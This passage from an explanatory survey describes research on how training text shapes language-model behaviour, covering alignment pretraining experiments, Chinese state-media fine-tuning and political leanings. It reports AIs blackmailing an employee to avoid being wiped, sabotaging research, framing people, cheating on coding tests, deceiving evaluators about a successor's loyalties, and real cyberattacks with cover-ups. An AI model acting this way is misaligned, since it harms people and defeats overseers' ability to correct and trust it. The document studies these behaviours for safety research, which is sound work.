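Most of the experiments so far tested what a model knows. Training text may also affect how a model behaves, and AI is a convenient subject for testing this because a chatbot is itself an AI. A chatbot's training text contains decades of fiction and commentary about machines that deceive people or seize power. A model that has learned to expect such behaviour from AIs might behave the same way when a prompt addresses it as an AI. The researcher Alex Turner named this possibility "self-fulfilling misalignment" in a 2025 essay. Misalignment means pursuing aims that a system's developers did not intend.

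Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Alignment Pretraining* by comparing four 6.9-billion-parameter models whose training corpora differed mainly in what they said about AI.

### Four corpora and 4,174 dilemmas

Every model was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text in pretraining and 50 billion tokens in midtraining. The midtraining data included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions to train the models on the test's format.

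One model was trained on unaltered web text. Its pretraining came from *Deep Ignorance*, the experiment on removing biology described earlier. For a second model, Tice and colleagues used a blocklist to remove most mentions of AI. The blocklist removed any page containing certain terms, such as "Skynet", "OpenAI" or "transformer". It also removed pages that combined a word for an intelligent machine, such as "robot", with a word from lists that included "kills", "dangerous" and "goals".

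The blocklist flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the midtraining data. Tice and colleagues replaced the flagged text with random repeats of the remaining pages, which kept the length of training the same. The filtered pretraining corpus therefore had 453.5 billion distinct tokens and about 46.5 billion repeated ones.

Tice and colleagues trained the other two models on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents about AIs facing dilemmas. To make these documents, they first gave Claude Opus 4.5 a collection of essays, blog posts, podcast transcripts and textbook chapters on AI safety, and had it write 4,174 questions. Each question describes an AI that must choose between two actions. In one question, the AI is designing its own successor. It can build a system that truly adopts the goals its developers specified, or one that is loyal to the old AI's values but looks obedient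 to evaluators.

For each of the 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts, language models then wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI takes the good option and about as many in which it takes the bad one. The documents imitate research papers, news reports, lectures and film synopses, and they explain why the AI chose one option and rejected the other. One model was trained on the positive documents and another on the negative ones, which made up about 1% of each model's training tokens. No documents were written for the 1,503 questions based on the textbook, so those questions test whether any effect carries over to new situations.

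### What the models chose

Tice and colleagues told each base model that it was an AI and asked every question in eight versions, using four layouts with the options in both orders. The table shows the share of misaligned choices.

| Training text about AI | Questions matched to the documents | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, with negative documents | 51% | 40% |
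| Unfiltered, with positive documents | 9% | 6% |

Adding positive text lowered the rate far more than removing most text about AI did. One reason is that a filter can do no more than remove all of a certain kind of text. The flagged pages were mostly about science, software, biology and the military, and probably few of them showed an AI making a decision. Without those pages, the model had little information to draw on when a prompt told it that it was an AI. The positive documents supplied about two million tokens of worked examples for every matched question, and many of them show an AI considering the bad option and rejecting it.

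Tice and colleagues also trained a model on both filtered web text and positive documents. It made misaligned choices on 4% of the questions in each set, only a few percentage points lower than with the positive documents alone.

The negative documents had a weaker effect. They raised the rate by six points on the matched questions and left it at 40% on the held-out ones. The simplest interpretation is that the model learned what AIs do in those particular scenarios and didn't apply it to others. The web may also already contain so many stories about dangerous AIs that another 1% makes little difference.

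A model that guessed, or always picked the first option, would score 50% on these questions, so the high scores are hard to interpret. The unfiltered model had the strongest preference for one position of all the models tested, so its 45% may partly reflect where the options appeared rather than what they said. If so, the 14-point gap between the unfiltered and filtered models overstates how much misaligned behaviour the model learned from the web text. The 9% result for the positive documents is more reliable, because picking by position could not produce a rate that low.

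### The same post-training for all four

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training, which used 2.15 million example conversations followed by more than 250,000 pairs of preferred and rejected responses. They tested the resulting assistants with several system prompts, which are standing instructions placed before a conversation.

| Training text about AI | Matched, no system prompt | Matched, "AI assistant" prompt | Matched, "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt | Held-out, "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt |
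|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 34.9% | 41.0% | 33.5% | 31.3% |
| Filtered | 30.8% | 31.4% | 27.7% | 23.1% |
| With negative documents | 26.9% | 26.8% | 20.9% | 14.5% |
| With positive documents | 13.2% | 12.4% | 9.3% | 7.1% |

The difference in pretraining still affected the models' choices when the prompt described the assistant as helpful, honest and harmless. The unfiltered model made the misaligned choice 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model pretrained with positive documents.

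The pretraining effect persisted through post-training, but this was a weak test because the post-training hardly covered the subject of the questions. When the prompt said only that the model was an AI assistant, the unfiltered model scored 41%, slightly below the 45% it scored as a base model. Tice and colleagues explain that their safety examples cover toxic language and dangerous requests, while their questions are about deception and power-seeking.

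Other models reached similar scores without the positive documents. With the same "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt, OLMo 2 7B made misaligned choices on 7.7% of the matched questions and Olmo 3 7B on 13.3%. Both had trained on far more text, and Olmo 3 had also gone through reinforcement learning, so the comparison gives little evidence about why they did well. But it shows that a model of this size can do well on the test without any special documents about AI.

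Most strangely, the model trained with negative documents ended up at 21%, below the unfiltered model's 34%. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has seen plenty of it. Results from the models that received the documents late cast some doubt on this.

### Early and late documents

The experiments on false facts did not settle whether early or late text has more influence. Tice and colleagues compared the two using the same kinds of documents. Some models were trained on about 5.5 billion tokens of these documents, spread throughout training. Others were trained on only 500 million tokens of them, either in midtraining or in a short round of continued pretraining afterwards.

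| Documents | When added | Base model, matched | Base model, held-out | After post-training, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Throughout | 9.2% | 5.9% | 9.3% |
| Positive | Midtraining only | 6.0% | 4.3% | 13.8% |
| Positive | After midtraining | 0.9% | 0.6% | 9.4% |
| Negative | Throughout | 50.8% | 40.1% | 20.9% |
| Negative | Midtraining only | 67.2% | 59.8% | 42.3% |
| Negative | After midtraining | 73.5% | 67.9% | 42.6% |

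The last column uses the "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt. In the base models, the documents had a stronger effect when they came later in training, even though the late models saw less than a tenth as many of them. Post-training removed most of this advantage for positive documents. A developer could still get much of the benefit by training an existing model on the documents, which costs far less than training a new one from scratch.

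Negative documents added late in training also raised the rate on held-out questions, to 60% and 68%. Negative stories can therefore affect situations they don't describe, even though the rate stayed at 40% in the main experiment, where the documents were mixed thinly throughout training.

The two models given negative documents late in training were built on the same pretrained model as the unfiltered one, and both finished above it, at about 42% against 34%. The only model with negative documents that finished below the unfiltered model came from a separate pretraining run, which could explain its low score. Its rate had also dropped sharply early in midtraining, even though the share of negative documents stayed the same, and Tice and colleagues could not explain the drop.

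General ability seems to fall only modestly on average. Across seven benchmarks, the unfiltered model averaged 49%, the model trained with positive documents throughout averaged 45%, and the models given positive documents late in training averaged 47%. But the model with positive documents throughout scored 11 points lower than the unfiltered model on both easy science questions (74% versus 85%) and everyday physical reasoning (55% versus 66%). The model with negative documents throughout also fell to 54% on physical reasoning, so the content of the documents probably did not cause the drop.

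### One run per condition

Each run took about 20,000 GPU-hours and cost about $35,000, and Tice and colleagues did not repeat any condition with a new random seed. Their error bars show how much one model's score varies across the eight versions of each question, not how much the score would change if they retrained the model.

As with the stereotype tests, a gap between two single runs has to exceed about 2.8 times the standard deviation between seeds to stand out from chance. Nobody has measured that standard deviation for this test. The 36-point drop from positive documents would stand out unless the standard deviation were above 13 points, but the 14-point drop from filtering would stand out only if it were below 5, and the 6-point rise from negative documents only if it were about 2 or less.

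Further support for the positive result comes from six base models that Tice and colleagues trained with positive documents, on filtered or unfiltered text and with the documents added early or late. All six made misaligned choices on less than 10% of the matched questions. The runs were not exact repeats, but they started from several different pretrained models, so a lucky random seed is unlikely to explain the result. The evidence for the effect of filtering without added documents comes from a single pair of models.

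That pair also differs in more than text about AI. Tice and colleagues designed the blocklist to catch every one of 230 example documents about misaligned machines, and accepted that it would catch many other documents too. It removed a report on a robot that finds land mines and a podcast transcript that was partly an advertisement for a networking course. The list includes "goals", so it would presumably also remove a page about robot football. The filter therefore took out a good deal of writing about technology and war. A fairer control would remove the same amount of technical and military text that doesn't mention AI.

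On a personality questionnaire, however, the filtered base model scored higher than the unfiltered one on undesirable traits such as psychopathy. Tice and colleagues think the filtered model had not learned well how an AI should behave, so its answers were closer to chance. If they are right, its better score on the dilemmas can't be a sign of generally better character.

### How far the effect of the documents reaches

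The documents with the largest effect were generated from the test questions. The instructions for writing each one contained the question, the action taken and the action rejected, though they told the writing model to paraphrase the options. Testing a model on these matched questions is like testing a student who has read thousands of essays about the exam questions. The held-out questions are a better test, but the same model wrote both sets in the same format and about many of the same themes. When Tice and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to answer as a misaligned AI would, it picked the misaligned option 99% of the time, compared with less than 1% under a benign prompt. The aligned option is evidently easy to recognise, so a model could do well on both sets by learning that AIs choose whatever sounds safer.

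Tice and colleagues tried two kinds of less closely matched text, and both did much worse than the documents based on the questions. The first was 881 million tokens of classic fiction with friendly AIs written in, including a *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. The second was stories about a virtuous character identified only by a reserved symbol. The stories may have done worse because many of their tokens go to scenery and plot, or because the models were too small to apply a lesson from a very different setting to an AI laboratory.

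In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described a test of the same documents on a stronger model, similar in size to the company's reasoning model o4-mini. One copy trained on 230,000 positive documents, another on 230,000 negative ones, and a third on neither. All three then learned to reason about mathematics and code but received no safety training.

On the questions from *Alignment Pretraining*, the copies ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller than in the original experiment. In ordinary chats, the copy with positive documents and the copy with negative documents scored similarly on most tests, and both did at least as well as the copy with neither. The copy with negative documents scored higher on one benchmark of concern for people's long-term welfare. When the models worked as agents, for instance on coding problems that they could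 pass only by cheating, the average scores did not differ significantly.

OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may make the subject of alignment more prominent to the model. The experiment can't confirm this because it didn't include a copy trained on the same amount of unrelated text. Still, the similar results for opposite documents are hard to reconcile with a simple version of the self-fulfilling hypothesis. If models imitated the AIs described in their training text, the two copies should have behaved differently in chats as well as on the questionnaire.

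Text written by people may also affect models differently from text that a language model writes for training. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied an effect in which fine-tuning on narrowly harmful material, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. They searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the internal features behind this effect, and found recurring stories of villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model had written from the same content did.

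The pairs differed from the documents in both format and phrasing, so Vetter and colleagues can't tell which caused the difference in results. Fine-tuning a finished model also differs from training one from scratch. But the result is a reason not to assume that a science-fiction novel has the same effect as a synthetic case study of equal length.

The positive documents also did not protect against fine-tuning on harmful advice. Tice and colleagues trained all four of their assistants on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports advice, and all four became broadly misaligned. By contrast, an ordinary round of further training on code and multiple-choice questions barely changed the assistants' scores.

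### Toxic text that makes a model easier to correct

An experiment on toxic language better supports the idea that a model can benefit from bad examples. Longpre and colleagues found in 2023 that filtering toxic text out of the training data can make a model worse at recognising such text. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* whether this filtering also makes a model harder to correct.

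Their reasoning starts from how a network stores concepts. Many concepts correspond to directions in the network's internal activations, and a network with more concepts than dimensions has to let some directions overlap. Li and colleagues measure this overlap, or entanglement, as

E(i) = max over j ≠ i of |vᵢ · vⱼ|

where vᵢ is the direction for concept i, scaled to length 1. At 0, developers can change one concept without touching any other. At 1, changing it changes another by just as much. In a toy network with 12 features and 4 dimensions, the largest overlap can't be less than 0.43. Features that were rare in the training data had the highest entanglement, and it fell as Li and colleagues added examples of them. A model that has seen little toxic text might therefore store toxicity in a direction that it also uses for something harmless.

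To test this on language, they trained models of about a billion parameters on C4, which had already been through a word filter, and added posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. The share of 4chan ranged from 0 to 25% in steps of five points, with two random seeds for each mix. They then had an automatic rater score the models' continuations of 3,000 prompts for toxicity, from 0 to 100:

| Treatment after pretraining | No 4chan | 10% 4chan |
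|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Instruction tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference alignment | 38.9 | 27.5 |

Steering means shifting the model's activations along the direction for toxicity while it generates text. Without treatment, the model trained with 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model. After every treatment it was the less toxic of the two, though only slightly after instruction tuning. With weak steering, it was less toxic than the clean model with strong steering, and its general prediction was damaged less (an error of 2.65 against 2.88). Strong steering brought its toxicity close to zero but raised its error to 3.23.

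Li and colleagues chose the 10% mix because it did best on this same test, which inflates the result somewhat. They also kept the amount of C4 constant, so the models with 4chan data were trained on more text in total. Their claim that toxic data makes a model more resistant to attack has weaker support. With strong steering, attacks succeeded 38.5% of the time against the model with 4chan data and 46% against the clean one, but with 200 prompts, the 95% margin of error for that difference is about 10 points.

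The pattern partly fits the experiment on AI documents. With the "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt, post-training lowered the misalignment rates of the three models with negative documents by 25 to 31 points, but lowered the unfiltered model's rate by only 11 points. However, the two models with late documents had much higher rates than the unfiltered model before post-training, and still had higher rates afterward. Neither experiment tested propaganda or political slant, so it is unknown whether removing one-sided political text would make a model's political leaning harder to correct.

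### Stories and principles for Claude

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has tried a similar approach on much stronger systems. In one fictional scenario, Claude manages a company's email and learns that it is about to be wiped and that the employee in charge is having an affair. Models in the Claude 4 family sometimes threatened to expose the affair. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, concluded that safety training had mostly covered ordinary chats, so in this unfamiliar setting the model relied on what pretraining had taught it about AIs in dramatic stories. As evidence, they report that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a related scenario when the AI in it was not named Claude.

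They therefore trained base models on stories about AIs that behave well and on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. They then briefly trained the models on ordinary chats. With a large set of documents and stories, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. None of the stories was designed around blackmail, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations, so this text resembled the test less than the documents in *Alignment Pretraining* did.

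The result seems to conflict with the poor results from *Huckleberry Finn*, but these models were larger and the stories explained the characters' reasons in detail. Kutasov and colleagues are unsure which features of the stories matter. They compared the stories with a baseline that used no extra documents, so some of the improvement could come from the additional training itself.

They also compared kinds of example conversations, with the share of bad behaviour averaged over three scenarios (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime):

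| Training examples | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| 30 million tokens of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar temptations, with fuller ethical reasoning | 3% |
| The same method, 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to users facing dilemmas | About 1% |

In the advice conversations, a person faces the dilemma and the AI helps them think it through. Training on these conversations worked as well as training on 28 times as much text modelled on the test, and the resulting model also did better on a broader automated audit. The result depended on the quality of the responses. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the last step, in which Claude rewrote each response to fit the constitution, the rate rose to 19%.

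The benefit of the constitution documents survived reinforcement learning on a smaller Claude model, whereas OpenAI's documents made little consistent difference outside the questionnaire. Several differences between the experiments could explain this. OpenAI used short case studies of unrelated AIs, then trained the model on mathematics and code. Anthropic's documents described one named character and gave reasons for its conduct, and the training that followed was aimed at harmlessness, which encouraged similar behavior.

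Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude and other AI systems had used cyberattacks against real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey argues for more research into what happens inside models, partly to anticipate how training will shape their alignment. These incidents were not tests of the documents and stories, so they don't overturn the fall from 65% to 19%. But Kutasov and colleagues had warned that their tests cover a limited set of situations and can't rule out harmful behaviour in others.

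Some of the training had narrow effects. Training on scenarios like those in the test lowered the test score without improving behaviour in wider audits. Even Claude Opus 4.5 gave different answers depending on whether it was asked what Claude believes or what it believes itself, which suggests that it had learned a description of Claude without fully applying it to itself.

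## Further training on partisan and state-controlled news

Tice and colleagues paid about $35,000 for each of their models, and a large one costs millions. Continued pretraining is much cheaper because researchers only train copies of a finished model. Many also save computing with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights W fixed and trains only a small correction made of two thin matrices, B and A:

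W′ = W + BA

If W has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it contains 25 million numbers. With a rank of 32, B is 5,000 by 32 and A is 32 by 5,000, so training adjusts 320,000 numbers, or 1.3% as many as W contains.

Further training is an imperfect substitute for retraining. The new text comes last, and text used later in training tends to affect a model more than earlier text. The extra training may also consist entirely of one kind of news. Finally, the model's answers may already lean one way or another, so the same articles could change one model's answers a lot and another's hardly at all.

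### Left and right, news and Reddit

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, used this method on two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They collected left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news, along with posts from left-leaning, right-leaning and non-political Reddit forums. After using a classifier to remove posts that looked hateful, they trained a separate copy of each model on each of the six collections, which were about the same size.

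They measured the results with the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test. RoBERTa predicts missing words, so they gave it the sentence "I ___ with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words like "agree" and "endorse" with those of words like "disagree" and "oppose". GPT-2 wrote a short response to each statement, and another model judged whether the response expressed agreement.

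Further training generally moved the scores toward the political leaning of the text. The most striking change came from left-leaning Reddit posts, which moved RoBERTa from 2.97 to −3.03 on the social scale, which runs from −10 (most liberal) to +10 (most conservative). Most shifts were much smaller. On average, Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and news moved it by 0.64. News had the larger effect on the economic scale, at 0.90 points compared with 0.61 for Reddit.

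Feng and colleagues also tried to make an extremely partisan model by training on more text and making more passes through it. The economic scores stayed near the centre, and the social scores changed somewhat but did not approach either end of the scale.

Later research gives reasons to doubt the questionnaire. Röttger and colleagues found that no earlier study using it had conclusively shown that its results hold up under rewording. They describe a 2023 test of paraphrased prompts in which GPT-2 was the least stable model. For *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four models on eight datasets, half of them political and half neutral, and collected almost 2,700 sets of test scores. Neutral text changed a model's score significantly in 26 of 32 comparisons, and political text did so in 24 of 32.

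RoBERTa's six-point move may therefore be partly due to further training itself, regardless of the text used. Comparing the copy trained on left-leaning text with the one trained on right-leaning text gives more reliable evidence, because both had extra training and any shift caused by that alone should largely cancel out. Kamal and colleagues counted how often scores moved but did not compare the effects of left-leaning and right-leaning text, so their result doesn't contradict the difference found between the two copies.

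*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the test, arguing that it gives a consistent basis for large comparisons and citing evidence that models lean the same way on different questionnaires. Feng and colleagues got similar findings from a second questionnaire, 8 Values. But Kamal and colleagues found that 8 Values scores also move after training on neutral text, so agreement between the two tests is only mildly reassuring.

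Feng and colleagues also found, without relying on a questionnaire, that training on partisan text changed how models judged factual claims. They trained the original RoBERTa and copies already trained on partisan text to detect misinformation, using the same examples for each. The original reached a balanced accuracy of 88.8%, and the copy trained on right-leaning Reddit posts reached 86.0%. Copies trained on left-leaning text were stricter with misinformation from right-leaning media and more lenient with left-leaning outlets, while copies trained on right-leaning text did the reverse.

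### Chinese news that the government scripted

The most careful experiment of this kind is one of six studies in *State media control influences large language models*, which Waight, Yang and colleagues published in *Nature* in May 2026. The other five examine training collections and commercial chatbots. In this one, the researchers gave Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, further training on Chinese text. Llama 2 had seen very little Chinese, so the Chinese state's phrasing was probably new to it. The model was also small enough to train on a single processor.

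They prepared three sets of documents:

- Scripted news consists of articles that newspapers printed on instructions from the central government, using text that the government had written.
- Other state-controlled news comes from the same group of newspapers, but without a government script. Each article matches a scripted one in broad topic, year and length.
- General web text is a random sample of Chinese pages from CulturaX, a cleaned collection based on Common Crawl. Waight and colleagues left out pages that overlapped with their collections of state-coordinated news.

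The news came from about a million articles that 46 newspapers published between 2012 and 2022. An earlier project had predicted which articles were scripted and flagged about 5.6% of them. Some of those predictions are presumably wrong, which would make the two sets of news more alike and the difference between their effects smaller.

Waight and colleagues trained a copy of the model on each set for 1,000 steps, with 64 examples per step and up to 512 tokens per example. Each copy therefore saw 64,000 examples and at most 33 million tokens. The matched news sets had only 41,517 articles each, so the examples must include repeats or several pieces of the same article. The researchers saved each copy every 100 steps. They then used the same 6,706 instructions, nearly all in English, to teach every saved version and the original Llama 2 to answer questions.

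They then asked each version 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system. GPT-4o compared each version's answers with the original model's and chose the one more favourable to China. If the extra training had no effect, each model's answers should be chosen about half the time.

After the first 6,400 scripted examples, the new model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. This was the first measurement, so the effect may have appeared well before then. The remaining 57,600 examples could raise the share by little more than 20 points before reaching 100%. Other state-controlled news and general web text also raised the share above half, but scripted news had the strongest effect.

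In this share, a slightly warmer answer counts the same as a complete reversal. Waight and colleagues therefore also had GPT-4o rate each answer separately as positive about China or not, and scripted news again produced the largest increase in positive answers. The table paraphrases some of the answers printed in their paper. Each further-trained model had been given 64,000 examples.

| Further training | Is China an autocracy? | Are Chinese local elections fair and just? |
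|---|---|---|
| None | Yes, power is concentrated in the central government | To a certain extent, since they follow the law and are monitored |
| Scripted news | No, it is a democracy whose socialist system reflects the will of the people | Yes, the government is committed to openness and punishes misconduct |
| Other state-controlled news | No, it is a socialist state with a hybrid political system | Yes, but there are problems, such as candidates needing government approval |
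| General web text | Yes, it is a unitary state led by the Communist Party | Yes, and China has a multi-party system |

Training on general web text hardly changed the answer about autocracy, but it made the answer about elections more favourable and also misleading, since one party governs China. Only the model trained on other state-controlled news described specific faults in the elections. Single answers vary too much to rank the three sets, so the average over 144 questions is a better basis for comparison.

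### What the comparison sets separate

Let F be the share of a model's answers that are favourable to China. The total effect of scripted news is then the sum of three differences:

F(scripted) − F(original) = [F(web) − F(original)] + [F(other news) − F(web)] + [F(scripted) − F(other news)]

Government scripts do not explain the difference between the web-text model and the original, because Waight and colleagues had removed the pages that resembled them. The state may still have an influence through censorship, which removes criticism from the Chinese web, so even a random sample of pages will contain less of it. Chinese authors may also write more warmly about their own country without any pressure. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but adding a set of Chinese-language pages from outside mainland China would help.

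Another possible explanation is that the extra training improved Llama 2's poor Chinese, and GPT-4o mistook better writing for a more favourable opinion. Waight and colleagues have some evidence against this. Better Chinese should also have made answers about other countries seem more favourable, but the effects were much smaller when they asked the same kinds of questions about five other countries, including the United States and North Korea.

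The difference between the web-text model and the one trained on other state-controlled news reflects what newspapers add, including their subjects and formal style. Comparing the model trained on scripted news with the one trained on other state-controlled news comes closest to isolating the effect of the scripts. But the articles were matched on topics as broad as "business and finance" and "local politics". If scripted articles mention Xi Jinping more often than their matches do, some of the extra favourability could come from that subject rather than the government's wording.

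### How certain is the 80%?

Treating the 144 questions as independent, the 95% interval for an 80% share is about ±6.5 points, from 73.5% to 86.5%.

The questions are not independent, however. Waight and colleagues made them by filling different names into 19 templates, such as "Is [leader] a dictator?" About a dozen ask whether China is a democracy, an autocracy, a dictatorship or something similar. In the extreme case where every question from a template gives the same result, there are only 19 independent results, and the interval widens to ±18 points (62% to 98%). Even this interval excludes 50%, so the scripted articles clearly changed this model's answers.

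It is harder to be sure that scripted news had more effect than other news. If one model won 80% of its comparisons and the other won 70%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would be about ±10 points if the questions were independent. Pairing the answers by question would narrow the interval somewhat, and the shared templates would widen it.

Neither interval accounts for random variation between training runs, because the ten saved versions for each set come from a single run. Both also assume that GPT-4o's judgments are correct. However, when people labelled a sample of similar comparisons in the audit of commercial models, correcting for the judge's errors barely changed the results.

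Waight and colleagues reached the same main conclusions when they repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model, and again with a smaller LoRA correction of rank 8. These repeats make it unlikely that the result was a fluke of one run, but they don't measure the standard deviation between seeds.

Translating the 6,706 instructions into Chinese also reduced how much each of the three sets of documents raised favourability. A commercial model with extensive post-training in Chinese might therefore show a smaller shift than Llama 2 did.

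### The effect in other languages

Waight and colleagues also asked the model trained on scripted news the same questions in other languages. The effect was strongest in simplified Chinese, the script of the training articles, followed by traditional Chinese and Japanese, then Korean. It was weaker in Russian, Spanish and Vietnamese, and the English answers also became somewhat more favourable.

This order roughly follows the number of tokens each language shares with simplified Chinese. Japanese uses many Chinese characters, so some of the weights that changed when the model trained on "党" (party) or "国" (country) are also used to answer Japanese questions. But shared tokens can't explain everything, because English shares almost none. Some of what the model learned must be less tied to a particular script.

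### Two encyclopedias with the same articles

Matching articles by exact subject avoids the problem of broad topics. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one copy of a model on the Wikipedia versions of 52,304 articles and another copy on the Grokipedia versions of the same articles. Grokipedia is an encyclopedia written by Grok, a model from the AI company xAI.

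Each copy held five-turn debates with simulated users instead of being asked for its opinions, and a panel of other models recorded whether it accepted the user's arguments. The users could defend the same position for different political reasons. For example, a left-wing user might oppose a tax increase because it burdens workers, and a right-wing user because it expands the state.

Elbouanani and colleagues report that, before fine-tuning, the models accepted arguments from left-leaning users more often than from right-leaning users, even when both defended the same position. Fine-tuning on different political text could largely erase this gap or reverse it. Training text can therefore affect whose arguments a model accepts as well as which side it takes.

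Volunteers wrote most of Wikipedia, while a language model wrote Grokipedia, so the copies learned from different styles and possibly different errors, as well as different politics. Having one model rewrite both encyclopedias in the same style, without changing their claims, would remove much of this confound.

### Beliefs from 343 short replies

Much smaller training sets can also shift a model's answers, at least about itself. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether ten models given further training only on reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, would also adopt the belief behind those reactions.

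A language model wrote roughly 343 replies for each of six beliefs: that the speaker is worthless, unlovable or incapable, and the three opposites. The replies almost never named the belief. Wu and colleagues trained a separate copy of each model on each set, then tested it on 60 items on other topics, such as how the speaker copes with a problem or explains an event. Each item offered six replies, one per belief, and they counted the reply with the highest average log-probability per token as the copy's choice.

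Before training, the models chose any given belief 16.7% of the time on average, the rate expected from guessing. Afterwards, they chose the trained belief 14.4 to 23.9 percentage points more often. The effect appeared in all ten models, which ranged from 1.7 billion to 70 billion parameters.

Wu and colleagues trained four of the models with three random seeds each, which few studies of training data have done:

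| Model | Shift, seed 42 | Shift, seed 7 | Shift, seed 123 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.3 points | 22.2 points | 20.6 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 19.4 points | 18.9 points | 19.2 points |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 20.0 points | 21.1 points | 21.4 points |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 17.8 points | 19.2 points | 19.7 points |

The largest gap between seeds is 2.7 points, far smaller than the effect. Each figure is an average over six trained copies, one for each belief, so results for a single belief will vary more.

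Even training on neutral replies made three of the models choose "worthy" 14 to 24 points more often. Someone who compared the "worthy" copies only with the untrained models would have attributed much of this increase to the belief. The "worthy" copies still chose "worthy" 5 to 17 points more often than the neutral ones.

The beliefs also affected answers to factual questions. Wu and colleagues added "I don't know" as an option to multiple-choice questions and compared copies trained to seem incapable with copies trained to seem capable. On questions that both answered correctly without this option, the "incapable" copies chose "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often. Their knowledge was about the same, so anyone counting only correct answers could have mistaken reluctance to answer for missing knowledge.

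Wu and colleagues also presented the same sentences as examples on a therapy worksheet instead of as the model's own replies. In Llama 3.1 8B, this cut the shift from 22.0 to 11.2 points. A newspaper article that reports someone else's view may therefore affect a model less than the same view written as the model's own answer, although the two formats in the experiment also differed in other ways.

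The other experiment replaced some of the replies in a training set. Replacement replies from a competing belief weakened the preference for the target belief by 6.2 points more than neutral ones did. If political text works similarly, articles that argue the other side would offset propaganda better than the same number of articles about sport.

But these beliefs are about the model itself, and a model's answers about China or taxes may be harder to change than its answers about its own competence. Much of the shift also came from a general preference for certain replies. When Wu and colleagues subtracted the score each reply received after the neutral prompt "Say something", the shift in Llama 3.1 8B fell to 6.1 points and no longer favoured the trained belief over others of the same tone.

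### From millions of tokens to trillions

The 6,400 scripted examples that changed Llama 2's answers contain at most 3.3 million tokens. In a training mix the size of Olmo 3's, about 5.9 trillion tokens, they would make up roughly one token in 1.8 million. The experiment does not show that such a small share would have any effect.

But real corpora contain far more of this text than the experiment used. Waight and colleagues found 3.1 million Chinese documents in CulturaX that matched state-coordinated news, about 480 times the number of examples used by the first measurement. CulturaX also contains 60 other Chinese documents for each of these. The answers of a model trained on the whole collection could shift more than Llama 2's if the total amount of state-coordinated text matters most, or less if its share of the training data does. The experiment can't show which matters more because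 it didn't mix the news with other text.

Researchers could further train an existing model to test whether its answers depend mainly on the share of scripted news in the added training text. They could mix a fixed amount of scripted news with increasing amounts of ordinary Chinese text, then repeat the series with more scripted news. If the share mattered most, adding ordinary text would steadily reduce the effect of the scripted news on the answers.

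The order of the training text is another problem. Waight and colleagues warn that their model was trained on the scripted news after everything else except the instructions, and that later training can overwrite what a model learned earlier (catastrophic forgetting). In a full training run, state news would be spread among trillions of other tokens. Tice and colleagues' documents about AI likewise had a stronger effect on base models when they came late in training. A simple check would be to train the scripted-news model on another 33 million tokens of ordinary Chinese text and ask the 144 questions again.

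## Whether opinions come from pretraining or from later training

Researchers disagree about which stage of training gives a chatbot its opinions. Some think a model learns its leanings from the trillions of tokens in pretraining, and that post-training mostly makes them visible. Others think a pretrained model can argue any side, and that the much smaller set of post-training data determines which one it takes. If the second view is right, a developer could change the pretraining data a great deal and still get a chatbot with the same opinions.

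### Base models that look neutral

Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 chatbots, ten times each. Nearly all the tests placed most of the chatbots left of centre. Five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families scored close to the centre on the same tests. Taken at face value, these results mean that the leaning comes from post-training.

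But the base models' scores were also mostly indistinguishable from those of a fake model that answered at random. On average, 42% of the base models' answers were invalid, compared with 11% of the chatbots'. Rozado checked the automatic labelling by hand and agreed with it on 93% of the sampled chatbot answers but only 56% of the base models' answers.

Rozado therefore calls the base-model result inconclusive and suggests that pretraining may create a left-wing leaning that appears only after politically neutral fine-tuning teaches the model to answer questions. Rozado also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 7 million tokens of left-wing or right-wing text, and the model's scores moved in the matching direction. This shows that later training can set a model's leaning, but not whether it created the leaning in the 24 chatbots.

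### Swapping the instruction data

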